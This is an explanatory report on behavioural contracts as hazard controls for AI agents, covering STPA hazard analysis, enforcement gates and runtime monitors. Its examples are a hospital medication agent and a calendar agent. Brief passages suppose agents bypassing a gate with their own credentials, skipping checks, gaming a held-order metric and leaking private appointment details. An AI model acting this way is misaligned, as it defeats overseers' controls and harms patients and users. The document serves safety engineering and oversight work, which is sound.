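# Behavioural contracts as hazard controls in safety cases for AI systems

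## What is a behavioural contract, and when is it a hazard control?

A behavioural contract states how an AI system may act, in a form that a program can check. It sets out the conditions the system assumes, the behaviour the system guarantees while those conditions hold, and the response if the guarantee is broken. For example, a contract for a customer-service agent might forbid refunds above a fixed sum without a manager's approval. It would assume that the approval records are accurate, and send any larger refund that lacks approval to a queue.

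Programmers have written contracts for code for more than thirty years, and safety engineers have adapted them to machinery such as aircraft brakes. More recently, researchers have begun writing them for AI agents, which are language models that act on other systems by calling tools such as a database query or a payment function. Much of this newer work consists of preprints with tests on constructed cases. Companies write such contracts for many reasons, including cost and tone. Sometimes an engineer proposes a contract as one of the measures that keep a system from hurting people, and an assessor must decide whether it qualifies.

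### The medication-order example

The medication-order example, a constructed case, illustrates the basic safety terms. A hospital runs an agent that drafts medication orders and commits them to the ordering system. The pharmacy then dispenses the drug. At 09:00 the agent fetches a patient's medication list to check for drug interactions. At 09:10 a doctor starts the patient on warfarin, which thins the blood, but the agent's copy of the list doesn't include it. At 09:20 the agent commits an order for ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely in a patient on warfarin.

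A hazard is a state of the system that, together with conditions around it, can lead to harm. The hazard in this example, H1, is that the agent commits an order based on an out-of-date medication list. The harm is the bleeding. H1 can occur without causing bleeding, for example if the entry missing from the list is a vitamin tablet.

A hazard control is any measure that makes a hazard less likely or its harm less severe, such as having a pharmacist read each order before dispensing. The hospital's engineers propose another control, contract C1. It assumes that the timestamps in the record are correct and that no order can bypass the gate, a small program between the agent and the ordering system. Under those assumptions, no order goes through unless the agent refreshed the list within the previous 15 minutes. If the list is older, the contract's fallback is for the gate to hold the order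 and alert a clinician. At 09:20 the list is 20 minutes old, so the gate holds the ibuprofen order.

Had the agent sent the same order at 09:12, the gate would have let it pass. The list would have been 12 minutes old, C1 would have held, and the warfarin would still have been missing. C1 limits the age of the list, whereas H1 concerns whether the list is current, and a change inside the 15-minute window falls between the two. That gap is part of the residual risk, the risk left after all controls are in place. The hospital enters it in the hazard log, the maintained record of each hazard, its causes, its controls, the evidence for them and the risk that remains. The log in turn feeds the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, for arguments that also cover properties such as security.)

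### Contracts between pieces of software

The word "contract" reached software largely through the programming-language designer Bertrand Meyer. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares a call from one piece of code to another with hiring a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but need not deal with parcels that are too big, too heavy or unpaid. In code, the caller's duties become a precondition, which must hold at the moment of the call, and the duties of the called routine become a postcondition, which must hold when the routine finishes. A failed precondition therefore indicates a bug in the caller, and a failed postcondition a bug in the routine. A third kind of condition, the invariant, constrains all the routines that work on the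 same data. For example, in a family tree stored as linked records, every child's record must point back to the right parent.

Meyer was writing about reliability, and some of the advice is poorly suited to safety. Under Meyer's rules, a routine may do anything when its precondition fails. Meyer also opposes redundant checks, arguing that exactly one party should be responsible for each condition and that extra code brings extra bugs. But in the hospital, the patient needs protection precisely when a precondition fails, and a second check may be worth its complexity if it catches what the first one missed. A behavioural contract for a dangerous system therefore has to specify the response when it is breached.

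Systems engineers use a related form called the assume-guarantee contract. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, trace it through Meyer to early logics for proving programs correct. They see its main benefit as making hidden assumptions explicit and assigning each responsibility to somebody. This matters most when, for instance, a carmaker assembles parts from suppliers who each made unstated assumptions about the rest of the vehicle.

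Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, carry the form over to language-model agents. Their contract is a triple (V, A, G): V is a set of propositions that a checker can evaluate, A is the assumption about the agent's surroundings, and G is the guarantee. In one of their examples, A requires a policy service to supply valid authorisation data, and G requires the agent to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. An agent M satisfies the contract when

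⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā,

where ⟦M⟧ is the set of behaviours M can produce and Ā is the set of behaviours in which the assumption fails. In words, everything the agent can do either meets the guarantee or happens in circumstances the contract does not cover.

That second branch is dangerous. Suppose the timestamps in the hospital record are wrong and the agent commits an order based on a day-old list that looks five minutes old. The behaviour lies in Ā, so the agent has satisfied C1 even though H1 has occurred. Xiao and colleagues use separate verdicts for failed assumptions and failed guarantees, and their checker blocks an action when either has definitely failed. This helps when the failure of an assumption is visible, such as when authorisation data is missing. It doesn't help when a clock is wrong without any visible sign, so the hospital needs separate evidence that the timestamps are correct.

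### When the component is a learned system

*Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that in Meyer's setting the supplier is code, and a violation is a defect in a component whose behaviour is in principle knowable. A programmer who sees a postcondition fail can read the routine and repair it. But if a language model refreshes the medication list on Monday and skips the refresh for the same request on Tuesday, there is no line of code to repair.

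Because many different outputs are acceptable, a contract cannot sensibly require one fixed output. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) has the contract accept a class of outcomes, including valid resolutions of the task, qualified abstentions and escalations to someone else. Under C1, an agent that refreshes the list twice and an agent that hands the whole question to a pharmacist both comply. Compliance also has to be measured as a frequency, since an agent that kept the rule in a hundred runs may break it in the next.

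*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds both points into a four-part contract, C = (P, I, G, R), where G now stands for "governance" rather than "guarantee". Invariants and governance constraints can each be hard or soft. A single breach of a hard constraint, such as a ban on revealing personal data, breaks the contract. A soft constraint, such as a professional tone, may be violated temporarily if the agent recovers within a set number of steps.

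| Part | Definition in Agent Behavioral Contracts | Matching piece of C1 |
|---|---|---|
| P, preconditions | Conditions on the initial state, before the agent starts | Correct timestamps, but only at the start of the session |
| I, invariants | Conditions on every state, hard or soft | A running comparison of the record's clock with the gate's clock, if the hospital adds one |
| G, governance | Conditions on every action, hard or soft | The 15-minute rule, as a hard constraint on committing an order |
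| R, recovery | A map from a broken soft constraint and the current state to a short sequence of corrective actions | None |

The last row is empty because R covers only soft constraints. C1's fallback responds to a threatened breach of a hard rule, so it has no place in the tuple and the hospital must specify it separately. The assumption that there is no route around the gate has no natural place in the tuple either. It concerns the hospital's network and passwords, which a monitor of the agent's states and actions does not cover.

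Under Bhardwaj's definition, an unpredictable agent satisfies such a contract if two conditions each hold with probability at least p. The first is that no hard constraint fails during the session. The second is that whenever the share of soft constraints that hold drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least that level within k steps. Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses. At p = 0.99, a hard constraint could still fail in up to ten of every 1,000 hospital sessions on average.

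In a worked example from the same paper, an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, so it completes 100 steps without a lapse only about 37% of the time. If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of lapses, the chance that no lapse goes unrepaired is at least 95%. That figure is encouraging when the lapses are in tone of voice, but not when they are in medication orders, because the pharmacy may have dispensed the drug before the agent recovers.

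Other agent contracts limit resource use. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a seven-part contract that limits how many tokens (the units of text a model processes), tool calls, and how much time and money an agent may use. It opens with two agents that exchanged clarifications in a loop for eleven days before anyone noticed, running up a bill of $47,000. A resource contract would have stopped them. However, the medication agent could stay within all of these limits and still commit the ibuprofen order.

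### Safety contracts, strong and weak

Safety engineers had already narrowed the general idea of a contract before anyone applied it to language models. Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues define a safety contract in *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems* as one that deals specifically with behaviour linked to hazard mitigation. In their example, an aircraft's wheel brakes can cause a low-speed collision during taxiing if they respond late, so the designers require a braking command within 10 milliseconds of the pedal signal. The braking system's contract guarantees this on a particular processor platform and compiler, provided that the hydraulics add no more than 4 milliseconds, the control unit 4, communication 0.1 and the emergency mode 1.

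A weak contract's guarantee applies only in contexts that meet its assumptions, so a new compiler can be enough to put the guarantee in doubt. A strong contract describes behaviour that must hold wherever the component is used, and its assumptions must always be true.

C1 as it stands is a weak contract, but it contains a strong one. The gate refuses any order whose list has no timestamp, or a timestamp more than 15 minutes old by the gate's own clock, and this should hold in any hospital that installs the gate. The further claim, that no order reaches the pharmacy on a list more than 15 minutes old, depends on this hospital's timestamps and network. Another hospital could reuse the evidence that the gate refuses such orders, but would have to establish the further claim for itself.

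### The text, the mechanism and the evidence

An engineer who says "there is a contract for that" may mean the text (a written rule), the mechanism (a program that enforces the rule) or the evidence (a set of test results). For C1, the text is the sentence about 15 minutes. The mechanism is the gate, which consists of code, a clock and a connection to the ordering system. The evidence might include a test in which engineers submit orders with a list 14 minutes old, a list 16 minutes old and a list with no timestamp. It might also include an attempt to reach the ordering system with the agent's own password. Any of the three can be sound while another is missing or wrong.

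Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, report a bug in an earlier version of their own software. One part stored the agent's state in nested form and another stored it flat. As a result, a constraint on leaked personal data worked correctly during enforcement but silently evaluated to false during measurement, and the same contract text produced two different compliance rates. They also insist that enforcing a contract and certifying how often a system satisfies it are separate claims, neither of which implies the other.

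Sljivo and colleagues attach the evidence to the contract, in the form C: ⟨A, G⟩; E. For the brakes, E is a timing analysis under the assumed conditions. They do this mainly so that engineers can see which analysis to repeat when a compiler or processor changes. For agents, the mechanism deserves at least as much scrutiny. *Bounded Loops* describes hand-written code that checks outputs of any shape, and concludes that the monitor itself then needs measuring.

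### What makes a contract a hazard control

A behavioural contract counts as a hazard control only if it addresses a named hazard, something outside the model enforces it, and it has a safe fallback.

We judge a rule by how well it controls the named hazard. For example, the rule "the agent refreshes the medication list at the start of every session" is nearly useless against H1 in a three-hour session, even though it sounds protective and a program could enforce it perfectly. Someone reviewing the rule without H1 in mind would have no reason to ask how long sessions last.

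Enforcement outside the model matters because the model is the component whose behaviour is in doubt. Safety engineering has a precedent in the safety kernel, an idea that Sljivo and colleagues take from the computer scientist John Rushby. A safety kernel is a small, separate mechanism that checks a complicated module's outputs against requirements from the hazard analysis. Because the kernel is much simpler than the rest of the system, engineers can build it to a high standard even where they cannot do so for the whole system. The gate in C1 compares two times, so engineers can test it thoroughly, which they cannot do for a language model's judgement about when a list is fresh enough.

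A fallback that stops an action is not always safe. Xiao and colleagues' checker returns "pass" or "block", and blocking a refund usually causes annoyance at most. But delaying an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis is itself a hazard. If the gate silently dropped the order, the ward would be waiting for a drug that nobody had ordered. C1 therefore alerts a clinician, who can refresh the list and release the order, and the hospital must make sure that someone answers the alert.

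A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, could contain the same sentence as C1: "Commit no order unless you refreshed the medication list within the previous 15 minutes." The hazard is the same, but the model has to apply the rule to itself, and if it fails to do so, nothing blocks the order. Some causes of H1 would also defeat the instruction. For example, a note in the record such as "medication list verified this morning" could lead the model to skip the refresh and treat the rule as satisfied, whereas the gate does not read the note.

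If a hazard control is any measure that makes a hazard less likely, the prompt is probably one, as is a poster telling staff to wash their hands. But the hospital would have to measure how often the prompt works with this model, and measure again whenever the vendor changed the model. The available evidence gives little reason to rely on it. Ye and Tan cite work in which language models often overran token budgets stated in the prompt when the budgets were tight. Bhardwaj calls prompt-level rules "fundamentally insufficient" for agents that act through tools, yet in the paper's own live tests the contract reached the model through the system prompt, and the software logged breaches of hard rules without attempting recovery. The hard constraints in those tests were therefore not hazard controls of the kind C1 is.

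The hospital should probably keep the sentence in the prompt anyway. Each order the agent sends based on an old list is a demand on the contract, meaning an occasion when the gate has to act to prevent H1. If the agent usually refreshes the list before sending an order, there are fewer demands, so the gate holds fewer orders and clinicians have fewer alerts to answer.

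## How does a hazard analysis lead to a contract?

A contract can control a hazard only if someone has first named the hazard and worked out how the system might get into it. Safety engineers have several methods for this, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which several recent papers on AI use. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, models who controls what, finds the commands that would be unsafe, and explains why they might occur.

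In many older methods, analysts split a system into parts and work out how each part could fail. STPA also covers accidents in which nothing fails. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars brought the ferries of Washington State to a standstill. To prevent theft, the rental company had installed a device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, and nobody could drive them ashore. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems, that an unsafe action can follow even when every component operates properly. H1 can arise this way in the constructed medication-order example. The record is accurate, the agent correctly checks the list it has, the ordering system accepts a valid order, and the patient gets ibuprofen while taking warfarin.

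### Losses, hazards and the control structure

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the hospital agent, the analysis can start with one loss, which is that a patient dies or is injured. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to it. Leveson and Thomas want each hazard to describe the whole system, not individual components, because naming a component narrows the search for causes too early. H1 should therefore read "the hospital has committed an order on an out-of-date medication list". This wording leaves out the agent, since a tired doctor could cause the same state. A second hazard, H2, is that a patient urgently needs a drug and has no committed order for it.

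Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. For H1, the constraint is that every committed order must rest on a current medication list. Leveson and Thomas add constraints for when the hazard occurs anyway. If the hospital has committed an order based on an old list, someone must notice and stop the drug before the patient takes it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes both kinds of constraint for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. One of its hazards is that the safeguards do not match a deployed model's actual capabilities. The first constraint requires them to match at all times, and the second requires the system to detect a mismatch, then either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.

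The next step is to diagram the controllers, the commands they send and the feedback they receive. Each controller has a process model, which is its internal picture of what it controls. The hospital agent's command is "commit this order", its feedback is the medication list it fetches, and its process model is the copy of that list it keeps. Doctors are controllers too, since they change the same patient's drugs directly.

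Drawing the arrows already shows that when a doctor changes the record, nothing sends the change to the agent, which gets the new list only when it requests it. The agent's process model is therefore wrong from 09:10, when the doctor starts the warfarin, until the next fetch. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum essay that applies these ideas to AI, divides a controller's needs into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and the agent's problem here is in sensing.

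### Four types of unsafe command

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, and the analyst takes every command through all of them. For "commit order", before anyone has thought of a gate, the result might look like this:

| Type | "Commit order" in the constructed example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent commits no antibiotic order for a patient with sepsis | H2 |
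| Given when it causes a hazard | The agent commits an order when the medication list has changed since the last fetch | H1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent commits the order first and fetches the list afterwards | H1 |
| | The agent commits an urgent order an hour late | H2 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable, because committing an order has no duration | None |

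The context of an unsafe command must state the real conditions. "The agent commits an order because its list wrongly appears current" describes a cause, which belongs in the next step. Analysts must also list an unsafe command even if a safeguard already exists, such as a pharmacist who reads each order, because the safeguard may not work.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which analyses a system built on language models, uses a checklist of six types that covers much the same errors in finer detail: absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. But a complete list of types does not ensure that the analyst considers every context. An analyst who never thinks of patients with kidney failure will not write a row for them.

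### Where the parts of C1 come from

Inverting the second row gives the constraint the hospital wants, which is that the agent must not commit an order if the list has changed since the last fetch. But suppose the record system supplies only the time of the fetch and sends no notice of changes. A gate can then check only the list's age, so the engineers replace "unchanged" with "fetched within the previous 15 minutes". The 09:12 order would pass this check even though the list had changed. If the record system numbered each version of the list, the gate could compare version numbers and block almost all such orders. The analysis therefore also gives the hospital a feature to request from its software supplier.

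The 15-minute figure needs its own justification. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" for such figures until engineers can justify one. If a patient's list changes at random, once every eight hours on average, a list fetched 15 minutes ago is out of date about 3% of the time, and one fetched 5 minutes ago about 1%. Changes probably cluster around ward rounds, so the hospital would have to check its own records.

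C1's assumptions come from the last step of STPA, in which the analyst writes loss scenarios. These explain why a controller might issue an unsafe command, or why a safe command might go astray afterwards. A controller can break down, follow a flawed procedure, receive an unsafe instruction from another controller, or have a wrong process model. Four scenarios for the hospital show how differently they bear on the contract:

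- In a long session, the agent skips the refresh and commits an order on an old list. The gate catches this.
- A clock fault stamps an old list as new, which is why C1 assumes correct timestamps.
- The agent uses its own password to send the order straight to the ordering system, which is why C1 assumes that there is no route around the gate.
- Another clinic prescribed the warfarin and never told the hospital. The list is fresh and wrong, and C1 does not help at all. The hospital needs another control, such as asking the patient.

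Leveson and Thomas warn against shortening scenarios to bare factors such as "clock fault", because the analyst then misses how factors combine. Writing good scenarios takes imagination, and newcomers can get stuck. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure to guide newcomers and help reviewers find gaps.

### An urgent order that waits too long

C1 still lacks a fallback, and H2 determines what it should be. The gate is a new controller, so the engineers must also check its command, "hold this order", against the same four types. They find that holding an order could delay an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis, so C1's fallback alerts a clinician as well as holding the order.

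Even then, C1 sets no time limit on the clinician's answer, so the gate could hold the antibiotic all night without breaking the contract. The hospital needs a second constraint that requires a clinician to release or reject a held urgent order within, say, five minutes. The two constraints are in tension because if the engineers shorten the 15-minute window, fewer old lists get through, but the gate holds more urgent orders.

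C1 and the delay constraint also need different mechanisms. C1 forbids an action, so the gate can enforce it by blocking the order. The delay constraint requires a person to act, so the gate can only start a timer and call someone else when the time runs out. If the agent never drafts the antibiotic order, nothing reaches the gate, and only a check that starts from the doctor's request would reveal the omission.

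At each stage, the analyst records which earlier item each new item came from, so an assessor can trace C1 back through an unsafe command to H1 and the injured patient. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) extends this chain to code. It derives 29 principles for an AI tool that helps write hazard analyses: 21 about the analysis it produces and 8 about the machinery around it. Each principle has an enforcement point in the released software, so an assessor can find the relevant code, but they would still need tests to know whether it works.

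### The calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives checkable rules for an agent from the losses it could cause. Its constructed example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar with three tools, which list all events, change an event and send an email. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague, Bob. With no attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting to 3 pm and discloses details of the appointment in its email to colleagues.

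Doshi and colleagues identify the stakeholders and what each one values, then define a loss for each value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely communication, so another is a delay in hearing about changes. They then ask which behaviour could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write two requirements. REQ1 limits notification emails to essential details (time, location, title and description) and excludes private information unless the user explicitly authorises it. REQ2 requires the agent to notify all other attendees promptly whenever it changes an event.

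A program cannot check either requirement as it stands, because "private" and "promptly" call for judgement. The team therefore translates each one into a specification:

- SPEC1, from REQ1, is an information-flow rule, which limits where data may go. All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient. Users may confirm privacy labels themselves.
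- SPEC2, from REQ2, is a temporal rule, which limits the order of actions. Every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each attendee.

SPEC1 forbids putting the title of the clinic appointment in an email to Bob because he is not attending, so no program has to work out that the title is sensitive.

Doshi and colleagues enforce such rules outside the agent, in four tiers:

| Tier | Effect | Calendar example |
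|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Denies a flow automatically | Private data going into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a flow | An email to each attendee after a change |
| Allowlist | Permits a flow without asking | The first notification to each attendee after a change |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

Developers can set the tiers more or less strictly. A cautious policy would block all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so this policy would also block the notifications that SPEC2 requires. A more flexible policy would hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

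SPEC1 also needs labels on the data. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, makes such labels optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels for every tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and whether its output is trustworthy. A label may also be "unsure", in which case the user has to confirm the action.

The team tested the idea by modelling it in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model contains execution steps, tools and labelled messages, and it defines a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps, up to a fixed bound, for a leak. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data went into an external email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none. Harmless sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing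 the participants, were still possible. This needed checking because rules that blocked everything would also prevent leaks.

Doshi and colleagues conclude that violations "cannot occur with the given tools". This is slightly more than a bounded search supports, since the search would miss a leak that takes more steps than the bound allows. The analyser also checked only a model of the rules. The team had not yet built the policy engine that would intercept a real agent's tool calls, so the study gives no failure rate for a running system. The check does not establish that the labels are correct either. If a tool marks the clinic appointment as public, the blocking rule will not stop its title from reaching Bob.

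### What the full method adds

The calendar study uses a light version of STPA. It goes from losses to behaviours without drawing a control structure or checking each tool call against the four types of unsafe control action. It is hard to judge whether the full method would have found more. Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every causal scenario that older methods found, and many others, at much lower cost, but they wrote the STPA handbook and are hardly neutral.

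Mylius (2025) applied all four steps of STPA to a frontier AI system in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The analysis found causes that an unstructured one may miss, including combinations of technical and human factors and cases where every process runs as designed. AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius also found better traceability, which lets analysts see what to redo when the system changes.

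This evidence supports little more than "may miss", because no second team analysed the same system without STPA. Mylius recommends a pilot in which a company compares STPA's results with those of its current methods. The effort need not be prohibitive. In a Google pilot on service reliability, which Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and catching these at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

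### What a contract leaves out

Even a thorough hazard analysis loses detail when engineers turn it into rules, partly because an enforcement point can check only the information it receives. C1's gate receives an order and a timestamp, so it cannot account for ibuprofen the patient took at home that morning. SPEC2 counts calls to the email tool, so a blank email satisfies it. The word "promptly" has also become "directly followed by", which specifies order but sets no deadline. If an email waits overnight for the user's confirmation, the calls are still in the right order, but Bob may not learn in time that his meeting has moved from noon to three.

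Other terms can be carried into the contract only if someone attaches a label or makes a judgement. SPEC1 checks whether a person is attending an event instead of whether the information is sensitive. This works for Bob but fails in other cases. For example, if an event's description mentions a colleague's illness, everyone attending is allowed to read it. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that labels take a lot of work to produce by hand and are unreliable when software infers them. The hospital's delay constraint has the same difficulty with "urgent". If the agent decides which orders are urgent, the component whose behaviour is in doubt also decides which patients the constraint protects.

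Nobody writes a rule for a harm they did not foresee. Economists and legal scholars have long studied the corresponding problem in agreements between people, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to AI. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every state of the world. People cannot write one because they cannot imagine every state, drafting terms for all the states they can imagine costs too much, and courts cannot enforce terms about facts that nobody can verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the designers of reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour in training, face parallel limits, and they therefore expect gaps even in careful designs.

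Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later leaves a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward covers only boxes. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either, because law, custom and her sense of guilt supply the missing term. The robot has nothing comparable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) restates the argument for language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right behaviour in each case.

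A behavioural contract specifies less than a reward function. It rules out certain actions and leaves the rest open, so it can be useful without being complete. But it protects against a particular harm, such as a broken vase, only if somebody thought of that harm. STPA makes the search for missing rules more systematic but can't show that the search is finished.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on the economics of incentives to warn that rewarding what is easy to measure can make people neglect what isn't. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may teach to the test. The hospital could create the same problem by training its agent to reduce the number of held orders. The agent might learn to fetch the list every 14 minutes without making better use of it.

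### Are narrow agents the answer?

Doshi and colleagues make specification easier by keeping the agent narrow. They argue that a general-purpose agent is hard to secure because its scope is too wide for anyone to state precise safety requirements, while a task-specific agent is easier to secure and can still be useful at work. The calendar agent can affect other people only by changing events or sending emails, so an analyst has two commands to examine closely.

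This reply works well for the agent's actions but less well for its surroundings. The robot that carried boxes was about as narrow as an agent can be, but the vase was part of its surroundings. Similarly, the medication agent has one dangerous command, but the circumstances in which an order could hurt a patient are too varied for anyone to list.

People can fill some of the gaps in a contract later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, expecting a third party with better information to fill the gaps. The clinician who answers the gate's alert and the calendar user who receives a confirmation request have similar roles. However, the clinician gets an alert only when the list is too old or has no timestamp, so if the list is fresh, an order that is dangerous in a way nobody foresaw goes straight to the pharmacy.

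A narrow agent therefore makes it realistic to write good contracts for the hazards analysts have found, but gives much less assurance about the hazards they have missed. Doshi and colleagues do not claim that their approach suits every use. They write that in safety-critical settings it may be right to give an agent very little autonomy, or not to use one.

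## How is a contract enforced while the system runs?

A program must apply the contract to each action before the action takes effect. To commit a medication order, a language model produces text that requests a tool call, and the host, the ordinary software around the model, runs the tool. The enforcement point, the place outside the model where a program can allow, hold or block an action, therefore belongs between the request and the tool. In the constructed medication-order example, the gate is the enforcement point.

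### One order, from the model to the ordering system

At 09:20 the agent asks to commit the ibuprofen order, using the list it fetched at 09:00. The request goes through five steps, and each depends on something different.

| Step | The 09:20 order | What the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | The host passes the request to the gate before running the tool | No other route leads to the ordering system |
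| Reading the state | The gate reads the list's timestamp and its own clock | Both readings are correct and recent |
| Verdict | The list is 20 minutes old, so the order fails C1 | The code matches the text of the rule, and the agent cannot alter it |
| Response | The gate holds the order and alerts a clinician | The gate can really stop the order, and someone answers |
| Logging | The gate records the order, both times, the verdict and the response | The agent cannot edit the log |

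Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analyses monitors that watch a system's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor must see every relevant step, be protected from tampering by the system, and be able to block the next step. Schneider warns that seeing every relevant step can take detailed knowledge of the system. To enforce a rule about sending messages, for example, engineers must find every way of sending one, including those deep in the software. The hospital can make this easier by giving the ordering system's password to the gate but not to the agent.

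Microsoft has published an open design for these steps, the Agent Control Specification. It defines eight points where a host can consult a policy: when the agent starts and shuts down, when input arrives and output leaves, and before and after each model or tool call. The host should check C1 just before a tool call. A check on the agent's final message would come too late, because the pharmacy could already have the order.

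In Microsoft's design, the policy check keeps no state between calls. The host supplies a snapshot of the information the policy needs, such as earlier tool calls or approvals. The check returns a verdict (allow, warn, deny or escalate), and the host carries it out. Even a flawless policy fails if the host leaves an approval out of the snapshot or does not enforce a denial. The specification also includes fail-closed handling for errors in the policy, the evidence or the verdict. Failing closed means blocking the action when a check fails or gives no answer, as the gate does when a list has no timestamp.

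Time also passes between the check and the action. Suppose the gate approves an order when the list is 14 minutes and 50 seconds old, but the ordering system is busy and commits the order two minutes later. The hospital has then broken C1, even though the gate applied the rule correctly. The engineers could prevent this by making each approval expire after a few seconds, or by having the ordering system check the list's age again as it commits the order.

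### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a system

Schneider proves that a monitor whose only power is to stop a system can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at some definite point, after which nothing can repair it. In symbols, let P be the set of runs that obey the rule. For every run σ outside P, there is a number i such that

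σᵢτ ∉ P for every continuation τ,

where σᵢ is the first i steps of σ. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs just two states, "no file read" and "file read", and in the second it blocks every attempt to send. C1 is also a safety property, because an order committed on an old list breaks it at that moment.

The rule "the clinician is eventually told about a held order" is not a safety property, because the monitor can never detect that it has been broken. However long the clinician has waited, the alert could still come. If the rule instead sets a deadline of five minutes, the monitor can detect a violation once five minutes have passed without an alert.

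A deadline does not make a rule enforceable by stopping the system, because the clock keeps running. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Their first example rule forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule by refusing logins, even though it cannot prevent the failure or the ticks. Their second rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because the violation occurs on a tick, which it cannot prevent.

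The hospital's five-minute limit for answering a held urgent order is of the second kind, so the gate has to act before the time runs out, for example by calling a second clinician after three minutes. The hospital therefore needs a monitor that can insert actions as well as stop them. Basin and colleagues mention other models of enforcement that allow this.

A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that depends on more than the run it observes. For example, whether a message reveals a secret can depend on what the system would have sent if the secret had been different. According to Schneider, monitors that are said to prevent such leaks actually enforce a stricter rule. The calendar agent's specification SPEC1 is stricter in this way, because it bars all private data from an email, including data that would give the recipient no new information.

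A stricter rule still prevents every violation of the original one, but it may also block harmless behaviour. At the extreme, a system that does nothing satisfies every rule that only forbids things. The term "safety property" is misleading in a hospital, because a gate that held every order would never violate C1 but would leave patients without antibiotics.

### Monitoring a sequence of actions

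Many contracts depend on what the agent did earlier. Xiao and colleagues built a monitor called ContrAgent for such contracts. It treats a session as a trace, which is an ordered list of the agent's tool calls and outputs. It tests simple facts about each entry, such as which tool the agent called, with what amount, and how many times so far. Contracts combine these facts using a temporal logic for finite traces, with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Software then translates a contract's assumption and guarantee into separate checkers that update with each new entry.

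At each point, a contract has one of three verdicts:

- Idle: the assumption has failed, and nothing later in the session can repair it.
- Fail: the guarantee has failed beyond repair, and the assumption has not.
- Active: neither has failed beyond repair, though the agent may still have duties to perform.

One of the paper's examples concerns refunds. The agent must obtain approval before any refund, and no refund may exceed $42. The guarantee can be written as

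(no refund until approval) and always (if refund, then amount ≤ $42).

Suppose the contract also assumes that the policy service supplies valid authorisation data. A constructed session might run as follows:

| Proposed action | Verdict | Reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer | Active | Approval is still missing but may come | Pass |
| Refund $30 | Fail | The refund comes before approval | Block |
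| Request approval, and receive it | Active | The first condition now holds | Pass |
| Refund $50 | Fail | The amount is over the limit | Block |
| Refund $40 | Active | Both conditions hold | Pass |

The monitor removes a blocked action from the trace, so the contract becomes active again and the agent can try something else. The monitor also tells the agent which contract the action would have broken and, where possible, what the agent must do first. If the policy service had returned invalid data, the contract would have become idle. The monitor could then have withheld the data from the agent, although withholding a tool's result doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

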